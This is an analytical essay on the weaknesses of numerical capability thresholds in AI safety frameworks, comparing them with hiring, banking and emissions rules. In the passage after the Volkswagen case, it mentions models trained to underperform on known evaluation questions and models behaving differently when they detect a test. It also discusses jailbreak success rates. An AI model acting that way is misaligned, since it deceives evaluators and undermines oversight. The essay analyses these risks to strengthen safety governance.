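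In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control, an observation that became known as Goodhart's law. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related law at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track.

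Goodhart's law can apply even when no one cheats. Kydland and Prescott simulated an economy in which a government adjusted an investment tax credit using its best estimate of how firms had behaved in the past. The new policy changed how firms invested, which made the estimate wrong. The government then made a new estimate and adjusted the policy again, and the firms changed their behavior again. In one simulation, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated until it did worse than if the government had left the tax credit alone. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round.

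A capability threshold has a similar weakness because it uses a test score as a proxy for an ability, and that ability as a proxy for a risk. Suppose that models that do well on a virology exam have usually also been good at helping novices in the laboratory. A developer adopts an exam score as its threshold, then filters virology papers out of its training data. Its next model fails the exam, but it may still be very good at working out from a photograph why an experiment failed, since it could have learned that from other branches of biology. The developer might have filtered the data in good faith, but the exam no longer predicts how well a model can help novices.

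Campbell's law concerns the people involved. If a launch depends on a score, staff will look harder for flaws in a bad result than in a good one. This problem is worse for dangerous-capability tests because a developer wants a low score and can often get one by doing less. A school that wants to inflate its exam results, by contrast, has to do something, such as coach its pupils or change their answers. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model may seem to lack an ability until testers prompt it differently, train it further or give it better tools. A team that is short of time will therefore tend to underestimate the model, even if nobody intends to.

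A company can also meet a threshold as written while defeating its purpose, much as Volkswagen's cars passed inspections but would have failed on the road. Kaplow (1997) notes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that parties may devise complicated schemes to get around simple legal commands. In a hypothetical case, a developer whose threshold applies to "any single model" could release one model that designs experiments and another that corrects them. Each would score below 10 percent alone, but a novice using both would succeed much more often.

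Ethics principles handle this case better, because a promise to avoid helping anyone build weapons covers the pair of models as clearly as it covers one. A framework could therefore combine a numerical threshold with a statement of purpose that can only add to the company's duties. Executives could then use the purpose to require safeguards for a model below the threshold, but not to excuse a model above it.

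### The incentive not to declare a crossing

A threshold matters most when the safeguards it requires are expensive, which is also when a company least wants to find it has reached the threshold. Painter mentioned a developer with about 30 employees who might all have to stop their research to put the required security in place. A company like that has a strong reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold. Larger companies can spare the staff but may have more revenue at stake.

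Let D be the cost to a company of declaring a crossing, including the cost of delay, L its loss if outsiders showed that it had wrongly denied one, and q the probability that they would. A company that cares only about money declares the crossing if q × L is greater than D. With invented figures of $200 million for D and $1 billion for L, it declares only if it thinks q is above 20 percent. Real companies have other motives, and some of their staff joined because of them. Still, toughening the response to a crossing raises D, which probably makes an honest finding less likely unless q or L rises too.

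Firm consequences give a company a reason to dispute the finding that triggers them. An ethics principle creates much less of this pressure, because a company that can admit to a fairness problem and launch anyway has little reason to deny it.

Developers can reduce D by preparing early. Painter said that if-then commitments had led companies to hire more people for security and safety than they otherwise would have, because executives realised that unfinished work in these areas might one day delay their most advanced models. If the safeguards are ready when the model is, the company loses little by declaring that the model has crossed a threshold. It also helps to let companies apply safeguards as a precaution, because they then don't have to announce that they have built something dangerous.

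Another remedy is a buffer, which the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends because tests can miss abilities. The company sets its trigger somewhat below the dangerous level, so that it has time to act and a margin for error. But the buffer also gives executives a new argument, because they can truthfully say that a model inside it has not been shown to be dangerous. According to the primer, testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. Someone always has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and that decision can be worth a great deal of money.

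### An illustration with five tests

A company can benefit from test error alone, even when the threshold is a fixed number. Suppose a developer's test errors are random and follow a bell curve, and its new model's true score is one standard deviation (a measure of how far test results typically stray from the true value) above the threshold. Any single test would then have about a 16% chance of putting the model below the threshold.

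The developer runs five tests with independent errors, so a low reading on one doesn't change the chance of a low reading on another. Suppose its framework lets it rely on any one test that reads below the line. It then avoids the safeguards unless all five tests read above the line, which happens with probability 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.42. Its chance of avoiding them is therefore 1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup>, about 58 percent. If any reading above the line triggers the safeguards instead, the developer avoids them only if all five tests read below it. The probability of that is 0.16<sup>5</sup>, about 0.01 percent.

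With the same model, tests and threshold, changing the rule for combining the results made the developer more than 5,000 times as likely to escape the threshold. A framework that includes the threshold but not this rule omits something at least as important. Leaving out test results also misleads readers. If the developer runs five tests and publishes only the lowest result, readers will assume a 16 percent chance of error when the real figure is 58 percent.

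The strict rule triggers unnecessary safeguards 58 percent of the time for a harmless model one standard deviation below the line, and a company could reasonably object to that. Averaging the five readings is a fairer compromise, since it gets either model wrong only about 1.3 percent of the time.

All of these figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic. The same team often runs all the tests with the same prompts and tools, so if it fails to bring out the model's abilities on one test, it will probably fail on the others. The table gives the chance that the dangerous model escapes the safeguards when the errors are independent, when they have a correlation of 0.5 between any two tests, and when they are the same on all five tests.

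| The model counts as below the line if | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one test reads below | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| at least three tests read below | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| the average reads below | 1.3% | 10% | 16% |
| all five tests read below | 0.01% | 1.5% | 16% |

Correlated errors make it harder to benefit from picking a lucky result, because there are fewer to pick from. But they badly weaken the strict rule. At a correlation of 0.5, the model passes it about 140 times as often as it would if the errors were independent. When all the errors are identical, five tests give no more information than one, and the rule for combining them makes no difference.

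A consistent bias is worse than correlated chance errors. If poor prompting lowers every score by two standard deviations, each test has an 84 percent chance of scoring below the line, and even the strict rule misses the model about 42 percent of the time. Adding more tests of the same kind would reduce that figure only slowly. A second team with different methods would probably help more, because it is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes.

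A buffer helps against both problems, but not enough to make up for a lenient rule. If the developer lowers its trigger by one standard deviation, a single unbiased test fails to flag the model only about 2 percent of the time. If the developer can run five independent tests and rely on any one of them, it still avoids the trigger about 11 percent of the time.

### Predictions

These arguments lead to several predictions about how companies and other organizations will treat numerical limits:

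- Companies will weaken precise thresholds mainly by amending them, and vague ones mainly by reinterpreting them. Ethics principles should therefore change less on paper even when companies honour them less.
- Amendments that relax a threshold will cluster around the time when a model approaches it. If companies were only correcting mistakes, they would tighten their thresholds about as often as they relaxed them, and the timing would have less to do with launches.
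- Whether the safeguards are ready will predict a company's finding better than the test results do. Companies will accept that a model may have crossed a line when the response is cheap, and will find reasons for doubt when it would mean a long delay.
- Where organizations in any field face a numerical limit and do their own measuring, an implausible number of results will fall just on the convenient side of it.
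- Thresholds will hold better where outsiders can see the evidence and impose a penalty, even if the thresholds are verbal. A precise number that only the company can check will do less.

The clearest evidence that thresholds are harder to weaken would be a company holding back a finished, profitable model for months because of a numerical threshold it had published, when no law required the delay and no safeguards were ready to deploy. If a company did the same because of an ethics principle, that would be equally good evidence that the wording of a commitment matters less than the theory suggests.

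## What happened when other rules relied on numbers?

Numerical limits have applied to American hiring, bank lending and diesel emissions for decades. The employers, banks and carmakers subject to them usually couldn't change the published limits, but they often controlled the measurements used to check compliance, such as which applicants an employer counted, how a bank estimated its own risk, or how an engine ran during a test. Outsiders who could take their own measurements caught some of these organizations, but those who had to rely on what the organizations published often couldn't tell evasion from compliance.

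### The four-fifths rule in hiring

The engineers who asked an ethics worker whether the threshold was 80 or 85 percent may have been thinking of American employment law. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted guidelines for identifying hiring procedures that disadvantage people of one race, sex or ethnic group. The guidelines compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who are selected. A rate below four-fifths (80 percent) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024).

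Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a company, which hires 30 of the women and 50 of the men. Dividing the women's selection rate of 30 percent by the men's 50 percent gives an impact ratio of 0.6, so the company falls below the 0.8 threshold. Much as in an if-then commitment, this means the company has to show that its procedure is a valid way of picking people who can do the job. If it can't, the procedure counts as discriminatory under the guidelines.

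Now suppose the company screens applications with software, which sends 70 of the women and 80 of the men to a human reviewer. An auditor who counts the people sent to the reviewer gets 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or 0.875, and the company passes. Both ratios are correct and describe the same applicants. The reviewer hired 43 percent of the women who got that far and 62.5 percent of the men, so most of the disparity arose after the software screening, and an audit of the software alone would miss it.

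The federal guidelines address this by first looking at the result of the whole hiring process, known as the "bottom line". Otherwise an employer could spread a disparity over several stages. Three rounds with an impact ratio of 0.85 would each pass, but together they would leave women with about 61 percent of men's chance of being hired. But if the whole process passes, the agencies usually won't examine its parts, so a biased exam can go unnoticed when a later interview happens to favour the group it disadvantaged.

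The agencies also have to use judgement both above and below the threshold. A company that hires 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men has a ratio of 0.6 too, but the difference could easily be chance, and the guidelines let the agencies disregard it. If a very large employer selects 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, its ratio is 0.9. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the agencies may still count it against the employer if it matters in practice. These exceptions are sensible because a ratio doesn't reflect sample size, but they also give a company's lawyers grounds for argument.

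Even so, the rule achieved a good deal. Employers had to keep records of the race and sex of the people they selected, and the agencies could hold missing records against an employer that had unusually few workers from one group. The rule also gave engineers who built hiring software a figure to aim for, which engineers working on most other fairness problems did not have.

The government later weakened the rule by changing what happened when an employer failed it. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Representative Bobby Scott wrote that in September 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, the agency announced it would end its disparate-impact investigations. These investigations look at unequal results and don't require proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The guidelines were still in force at the time.

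The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the EEOC's chair, concluded that the guidelines were unconstitutional. In its view, an employer has to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks presumably meet that standard. The company with a ratio of 0.6 would then have much less to prove, even though its ratio had not changed.

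The opinion mainly argues that employers who fear liability for a bad ratio may start making decisions by race to fix it, which is also an objection to numerical targets. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The opposing argument goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court decision, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which held that a job requirement that shuts out one group and has little to do with the work is not excused just because the employer didn't intend to discriminate. If employers had to justify only irrational practices, many such requirements would survive.

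In July 2026, the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* reported that the EEOC planned to finish withdrawing its interpretive guidelines in November. Private plaintiffs could still sue under the statute, but they would no longer have the support of the agency's investigators, and employers would lose an accepted method of defending their tests.

An AI developer could likewise weaken its response to a model reaching a capability threshold, and a reader who compared only the thresholds in its old and new frameworks would see no change. The comparison is too favorable to AI developers in one respect. An employer can calculate selection rates from ordinary personnel records, but a developer has to design a test before it has any number, and so has more choices to make.

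### New York City's bias audits

New York City applied the impact ratio directly to software. Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. An employer with a bad result mainly risks embarrassment or a lawsuit under another law.

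Employers and auditors have a lot of discretion over how they produce the ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI audits, notes that an employer may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the choice. The city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report problems with data reliability and with the ratios themselves. They have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for a firm that sells auditing software, but they also have direct experience of preparing these audits.

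The largest gap comes before any of these choices, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

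Wright and colleagues describe those figures as "null compliance" rather than mass disobedience, because outsiders can't tell why an employer has posted nothing. The employer might be breaking the law, or it might not use such software. It might also have decided that its recruiters have enough say that the law doesn't cover the software.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse ratios may have decided that the law did not apply to them. This is consistent with the prediction that when organizations do their own measuring, results will cluster on the favorable side of a threshold, but the support is weak because nobody knows what the missing audits would have shown.

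The city's regulator had similar trouble. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. A summary reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that officials struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

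This makes enforcement by complaint nearly useless, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Local Law 144 made public some ratios that would otherwise have stayed private, but it let the organizations it was meant to constrain decide whether it applied. Safety frameworks have a similar weakness if they require tests only for models that the developer considers sufficiently new or capable. A framework could reduce this weakness by requiring the developer to publish a decision on whether to test each model, with reasons whenever it skips the tests. Anyone could then see a breach if the developer published nothing.

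### Why one fairness number is not enough

Even if a ratio were well enforced, people would still argue over which ratio to use. Suppose a warehouse job requires previous experience, which 50 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants have. The employer's software predicts who has it from short application forms. Among the men, it passes 40 of the 50 with experience and 10 of the 50 without, so 80 percent of the men it passes are experienced.

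The table shows three ways the software could treat the women. In each case it passes 16 of the 20 experienced women, the same 80 percent as for men. Only the number of inexperienced women it passes changes.

| Aim | Women passed | Impact ratio | Share of passed women with experience | Share of inexperienced women passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as for men | 32 | 0.64 | 50% | 20% |
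| A pass means the same for women and men | 20 | 0.40 | 80% | 5% |
| Meet the four-fifths rule | 40 | 0.80 | 40% | 30% |

Each aim is a reasonable idea of fairness, but no row achieves all of them. In the first row, inexperienced men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted, but a manager has less reason to believe that a shortlisted woman is experienced than that a shortlisted man is. In the second, stricter screening of inexperienced women fixes that but lowers the impact ratio. In the third, shortlisting more inexperienced women raises the ratio.

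Better engineering doesn't remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that has the experience, t the share of experienced applicants who pass, and f the share of inexperienced applicants who pass. Then the share of passed applicants with experience is pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f). If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, this share must also differ, unless f is zero. Software that made no errors would still pass 50 men and 20 women, and the ratio of 0.4 would fail the four-fifths rule. The employer would then have to show that the job needs the experience.

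Capability thresholds mostly avoid this conflict, because testing whether a model can coach a novice through a laboratory task doesn't involve dividing a fixed set of errors between groups of people. Developers can still choose between a written exam and a laboratory trial, which may give different results. In principle, they could resolve that difference with a better trial, but an employer can't determine by testing which kind of fairness matters most.

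### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The international Basel rules require a bank to hold capital in proportion to the risks it takes. Shareholders' money is expensive, so a bank that can present its loans as safer can save money or lend more.

Under the simpler version of these rules, a bank that lends €1 million to a company without a credit rating needs €80,000 of capital, however sound the company is. Because this crude rule doesn't reward lending to safer companies, regulators let large banks use their own models. A bank with an approved model estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year and puts it into an official formula. With the formula's usual assumptions for company loans, an estimate of 1 percent leads to a requirement of about €74,000,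 and an estimate of 0.5 percent to about €56,000. The official limit is the same in both cases, but lowering the bank's own estimate by half a percentage point reduces the required capital by about a quarter.

German banks moved to the model-based approach in stages, which made it possible to see what they did with this freedom. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used records of individual loans to compare lending under the two approaches. The change came just before the 2008 financial crisis, when defaults would probably have risen anyway. Because both approaches were in use at once, the comparison could separate the effect of the models from the effect of the crisis.

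The banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet the banks assigned them significantly lower risk weights and so held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier. Honest mistakes in the models would explain the low estimates, but wouldn't so easily explain the higher interest rates.

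The reform also favored large banks, which could afford to build models. Behn and colleagues found that these banks' capital requirements fell and that they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks. Although the new rules were supposed to match capital more closely to risk, the banks' total credit risk increased. Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. But a flat charge of €80,000 is simple because it ignores most of what makes one loan riskier than another. Compute thresholds for AI involve the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy about risk.

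A study of trading, where feedback is faster, comes closer to showing intent. A bank reports the value-at-risk of its trading portfolio, which is a loss it expects to exceed on only about one trading day in a hundred. The regulator multiplies that figure to set the capital charge, according to slides by Begley and colleagues. To calculate value-at-risk, the bank estimates how much each asset's price moves and which prices move together, and it chooses which period of past data to use. A calm period usually produces a lower figure.

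Regulators check a bank's reported value-at-risk by counting exceptions, the days on which its loss exceeded the reported figure. Under the rules of the time, the bank's charge was the reported figure times a multiplier, which was 3 for up to four exceptions in a year and rose in steps to 4. Suppose a bank reports only 80 percent of its true value-at-risk. Its charge immediately falls from 3 times the true figure to 2.4 times. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, which brings the charge back to 3 times the true figure (0.8 × 3.75 = 3).

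The penalty in this example is about the right size, but it comes too late. The bank saves capital from the first day, while the exceptions take months to accumulate. A bank that is short of capital now may gladly accept a later penalty in return for those savings, though a healthy bank has little reason to. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes the same choice between lower requirements today and penalties later if supervisors detect the understatement.

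In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found the pattern this reasoning predicts. When a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its own reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. In a 2014 draft, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity tripled the number of such losses. The pattern was especially common at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

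Begley and colleagues' results support the view that incentives caused at least some of the under-reporting. Turbulent markets could also produce under-reporting that isn't strategic, since they both reduce a bank's equity and make its model out of date. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. A bank trying to save capital would respond to that change, and there is no reason to expect the effects of turbulence to shift at the same point.

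In both studies the banks left the capital requirement alone and chose lenient measurement methods, usually in models that a supervisor had approved. But researchers could detect this because each bank had recorded its expectations as numbers, which could be compared with actual defaults. A promise to "lend prudently" would have given them nothing to compare.

AI developers resemble these banks in that they run their own tests and choose many of the methods. But a bank's forecasts can be checked against about 250 trading results a year and against which of its loans default. There are too few catastrophes caused by AI models to check a developer's forecast in the same way, and hopefully there always will be. A developer could therefore underestimate a model's capabilities for years without anything like an exception to reveal the error. The nearest substitute is for outsiders to repeat the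 developer's tests and see whether they can get the model to do more.

### Volkswagen's test-evading software

Emissions limits look like the easiest of these numbers to enforce. Nitrogen oxides are gases that contribute to smog and asthma, and an instrument can measure them in grams. American rules limited most new diesel cars to 0.07 grams per mile. Carmakers had to show that a model met the limit in a laboratory test, with the car running on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds.

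Because the schedule was fixed, software could recognise it. Volkswagen's software used clues including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these matched the official procedure, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that about 482,000 cars in the United States were potentially affected.

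Volkswagen controlled the product and much of the evidence about it. Manufacturers ran most of the checks on cars already in use, while the EPA itself tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither programme caught the software. The EPA's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but it used the same predictable procedure, so its results were just as misleading.

The researchers who exposed the problem were studying how diesel cars performed on American roads, not looking for fraud. They were a team from West Virginia University, hired by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. They drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 fitted with portable measuring equipment. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the equipment, or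 to argue that no diesel could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

After seeing these results in 2014, the EPA and California's air regulator questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's engineers tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The regulators then made it clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels until it properly explained the emissions. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens emissions controls in normal use. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

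Volkswagen committed the clearest breach of any organization in these cases. But its cars met the numerical limit under the official test, so a rule consisting only of that limit and that test might have left it with a defence. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from the California regulator CARB, explains that cars with defeat devices could not be certified. That ban depended on how the car behaved in ordinary driving. A statement of purpose could play the same role in a safety framework.

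The limit was still essential. Without it, the West Virginia team would have found only that some diesels were dirtier than others, and Volkswagen could have called its cars reasonably clean. But a car emitting 15 times the limit was clearly far outside any plausible margin of error, and a discrepancy that large made up for the small number of cars tested.

The comparison with AI is strongest where tests are predictable. A developer that knows exactly which questions an evaluation contains can train a model to do badly on them while leaving the dangerous ability largely intact. A model might also behave differently when something looks like a test, even if no engineer intended it to. Changing the tasks and keeping some of them secret would help with both problems, much as testing cars on ordinary roads did.

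Access is harder to reproduce for AI models. The West Virginia team didn't need permission to drive a car that any customer could buy, and that car was the complete product. Outsiders can usually pay to use a released AI model, but the public version has safeguards that may block the requests an evaluator needs to make. Repeated refusals show that the safeguards are working but reveal little about what the model could do without them. Before release, when a capability threshold is supposed to affect the decision, outsiders can't test the model unless the developer lets them.

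## How much of a capability threshold is actually quantified?

AI developers describe most of their capability thresholds in words because nobody has an instrument that measures how much a model helps someone make a weapon. Their safety frameworks contain many figures, but these mostly set deadlines, define how bad a catastrophe would have to be to count, or measure how fast AI research is moving.

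Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, lists thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own thresholds, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the EU. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but the company was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September. Stelling and colleagues quote the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

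Companies could write four kinds of threshold, and they use verbal descriptions far more than the other three.

| Kind of threshold | Example | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal description of an ability | Anthropic: a model that can "significantly help" people make weapons | How much help is significant |
| Numerical alert level on a test | OpenAI: "levels of performance that have been pre-determined" | The levels, which the framework does not give |
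| Numerical limit on a model's behavior | Illustration by Stelling and colleagues: "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" | Who makes the attempts, and how many they get |
| Limit on estimated risk | OpenAI: remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels" | How likely and how large a harm is acceptable |

### What "significantly" leaves open

Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Suppose 2 of 40 novices complete a harmless stand-in task without the model, and 6 of 40 complete it with the model. The success rate has tripled, but it has risen by only ten percentage points. The difference is also not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce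 a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Anthropic's wording doesn't specify which of these measures counts.

Anthropic also uses the word "significantly" in the safeguards it recommends once a model has crossed the threshold. A developer should then make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The vagueness therefore affects both whether safeguards are needed and whether they are good enough.

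Detail can make a verbal threshold more specific without giving it a numerical cutoff. Anthropic's threshold for new types of weapon covers models that can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In footnotes, Anthropic suggests that such a team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities, that the experts might number in the hundreds, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Reviewers who read these notes will have a similar team and project in mind, but they still have to judge whether the model is as useful as the expert.

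OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds mix vague terms with fairly strict ones. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". People can argue about "many" and "hardened", but "without human intervention" looks like a yes-or-no condition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that the Astra model met this threshold, described the model as working "without a person guiding each step". That may be only a paraphrase for a general audience, but taken literally it also covers a model that needs a person to get it unstuck once a day, which the original wording arguably excludes. The looser reading makes the threshold easier to reach and so demands more of OpenAI, while a company that wanted to deny crossing the threshold could insist on the stricter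 one.

The other companies' wording is no more exact. In the 2025 texts, Google DeepMind looked for "uplift in reference scenarios" in assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for models "substantially accelerating" AI research progress compared with historical rates. Amazon aimed not to expose capabilities with "the potential to create severe risks". It was much more exact about protecting its models from theft, with nearly three pages on security that named encryption standards. But according to Stelling and colleagues, it listed its safeguards against misuse without specifying which ones applied at which level of capability.

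### More useful than what?

Any claim that a model gives people extra help depends on what they would have used instead. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. "Meaningful" is as vague as Anthropic's "significantly", but the fixed date provides some of the precision that people usually expect from a number.

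Suppose novices succeed at a task 5 percent of the time with the tools of 2021 and 12 percent of the time with the best models that other companies now sell. A new model raises the figure to 13 percent. That is a gain of eight percentage points over the 2021 tools but only one over the rival models, which a company could reasonably call negligible. If every developer compared its next model with the previous one from a rival, success rates could climb from 5 percent to 50 percent without any company finding that its own model made much difference.

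Two of the 2025 frameworks allowed for something like this. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a dangerous scenario, and Google DeepMind judged its models against "widely available" ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that under such wording, one developer that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. The moving comparison measures how much one company adds to the danger. There is a case for using it, since withholding a model does little good if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But a comparison with a fixed date measures how far AI as a whole has raised the danger, and a company can't change that result by pointing to its competitors.

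### Numbers for the speed of AI research

Developers have come closest to quantifying thresholds for the automation of their own work, perhaps because they already have records of it. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI self-improvement reaches the Critical level if it produces a new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of completing a step like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the same step would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024.

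The figure is precise but lenient. A company developing models four times as fast as in 2024 would still be below it. A company that reached the fivefold speed would have to sustain it for several months before the threshold applied, and in three months it could produce three more generations of models. OpenAI calls the figure a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a "leading indicator", the arrival of a "superhuman research-scientist agent". This second indicator could trigger the threshold earlier and so might give a timely warning, but it is defined in words, without a number.

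Anthropic's comparable threshold requires only double the previous rate of progress, though on a different measure. It also applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". If these employees cost $400 million a year, models that did all their work for $2 billion would qualify. Accountants could check the cost fairly easily. It is harder to judge whether the models can "fully substitute" for the staff, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

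### Test scores that sound an alarm

A developer can avoid some of these arguments by choosing a test and fixing a score in advance. OpenAI says it tests its models before deployment and presets the levels of performance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The results inform the decision but don't settle it. OpenAI also consults experts and commissions more expensive studies, and its final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

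This is a sensible way to use an imperfect test, but the framework doesn't publish the preset levels, so readers can't see how cautious they are or whether OpenAI has moved them. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that the company's other framework hardly described its capability evaluations, and that readers had to look for them in the reports OpenAI publishes with each model. A company can change the tests in such a report without amending its framework. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but left them out of the final version.

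OpenAI presents its thresholds as more numerical than they appear in its published documents. The Frontier Governance Framework describes a tier system that "quantifies model capabilities" relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its middle tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" threshold almost word for word. OpenAI may well attach numbers to these tiers internally. An outsider checking whether a model belonged in the middle tier would have only the description and a few examples, such as the ability to troubleshoot a problem accurately.

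### Limits on behavior

Instead of measuring what a model is able to do, a company could set a limit on how often it does something harmful in tests. Such limits suit safeguards well, because a tester can count how many attempts to get dangerous advice succeed. Yet none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored above 10 percent for putting a number on how well its safeguards against misuse must work. Their example of what they had hoped to find was a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. (A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets a model past its safeguards.)

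How strict a 1 percent failure rate is depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. Over 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95 percent. To keep it at 5 percent over 300 attempts, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 6,000. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from refusals and the company may ban them. The failure rate also depends on who is attacking. A skilled person might get past a model's safeguards within an afternoon even if the model refuses 99 percent of a fixed list of prompts.

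Anthropic instead promises to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the software it introduced to screen conversations for dangerous content. This promise sets no failure rate, but it names a real system that testers could attack alongside its successor. If the newer filter let through twice as many dangerous answers under the same attacks, Anthropic would struggle to call it equally robust. This comparison could be a firmer standard than a percentage the company calculated on a test it chose, if someone outside the company can run both systems.

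### Limits on risk

OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, and it promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It doesn't publish a number for "acceptable". Its published figures define how large a harm must be for its frameworks to cover it. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means death or serious injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

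An attack that killed 500 people and cost $20 billion would be far above the threshold in OpenAI's legal document but below the one in its other document. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that it has other safeguards against smaller harms. Even so, the difference shows how much a precise figure can leave out. xAI's 2025 framework set its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, which is closer to the threshold in OpenAI's legal document.

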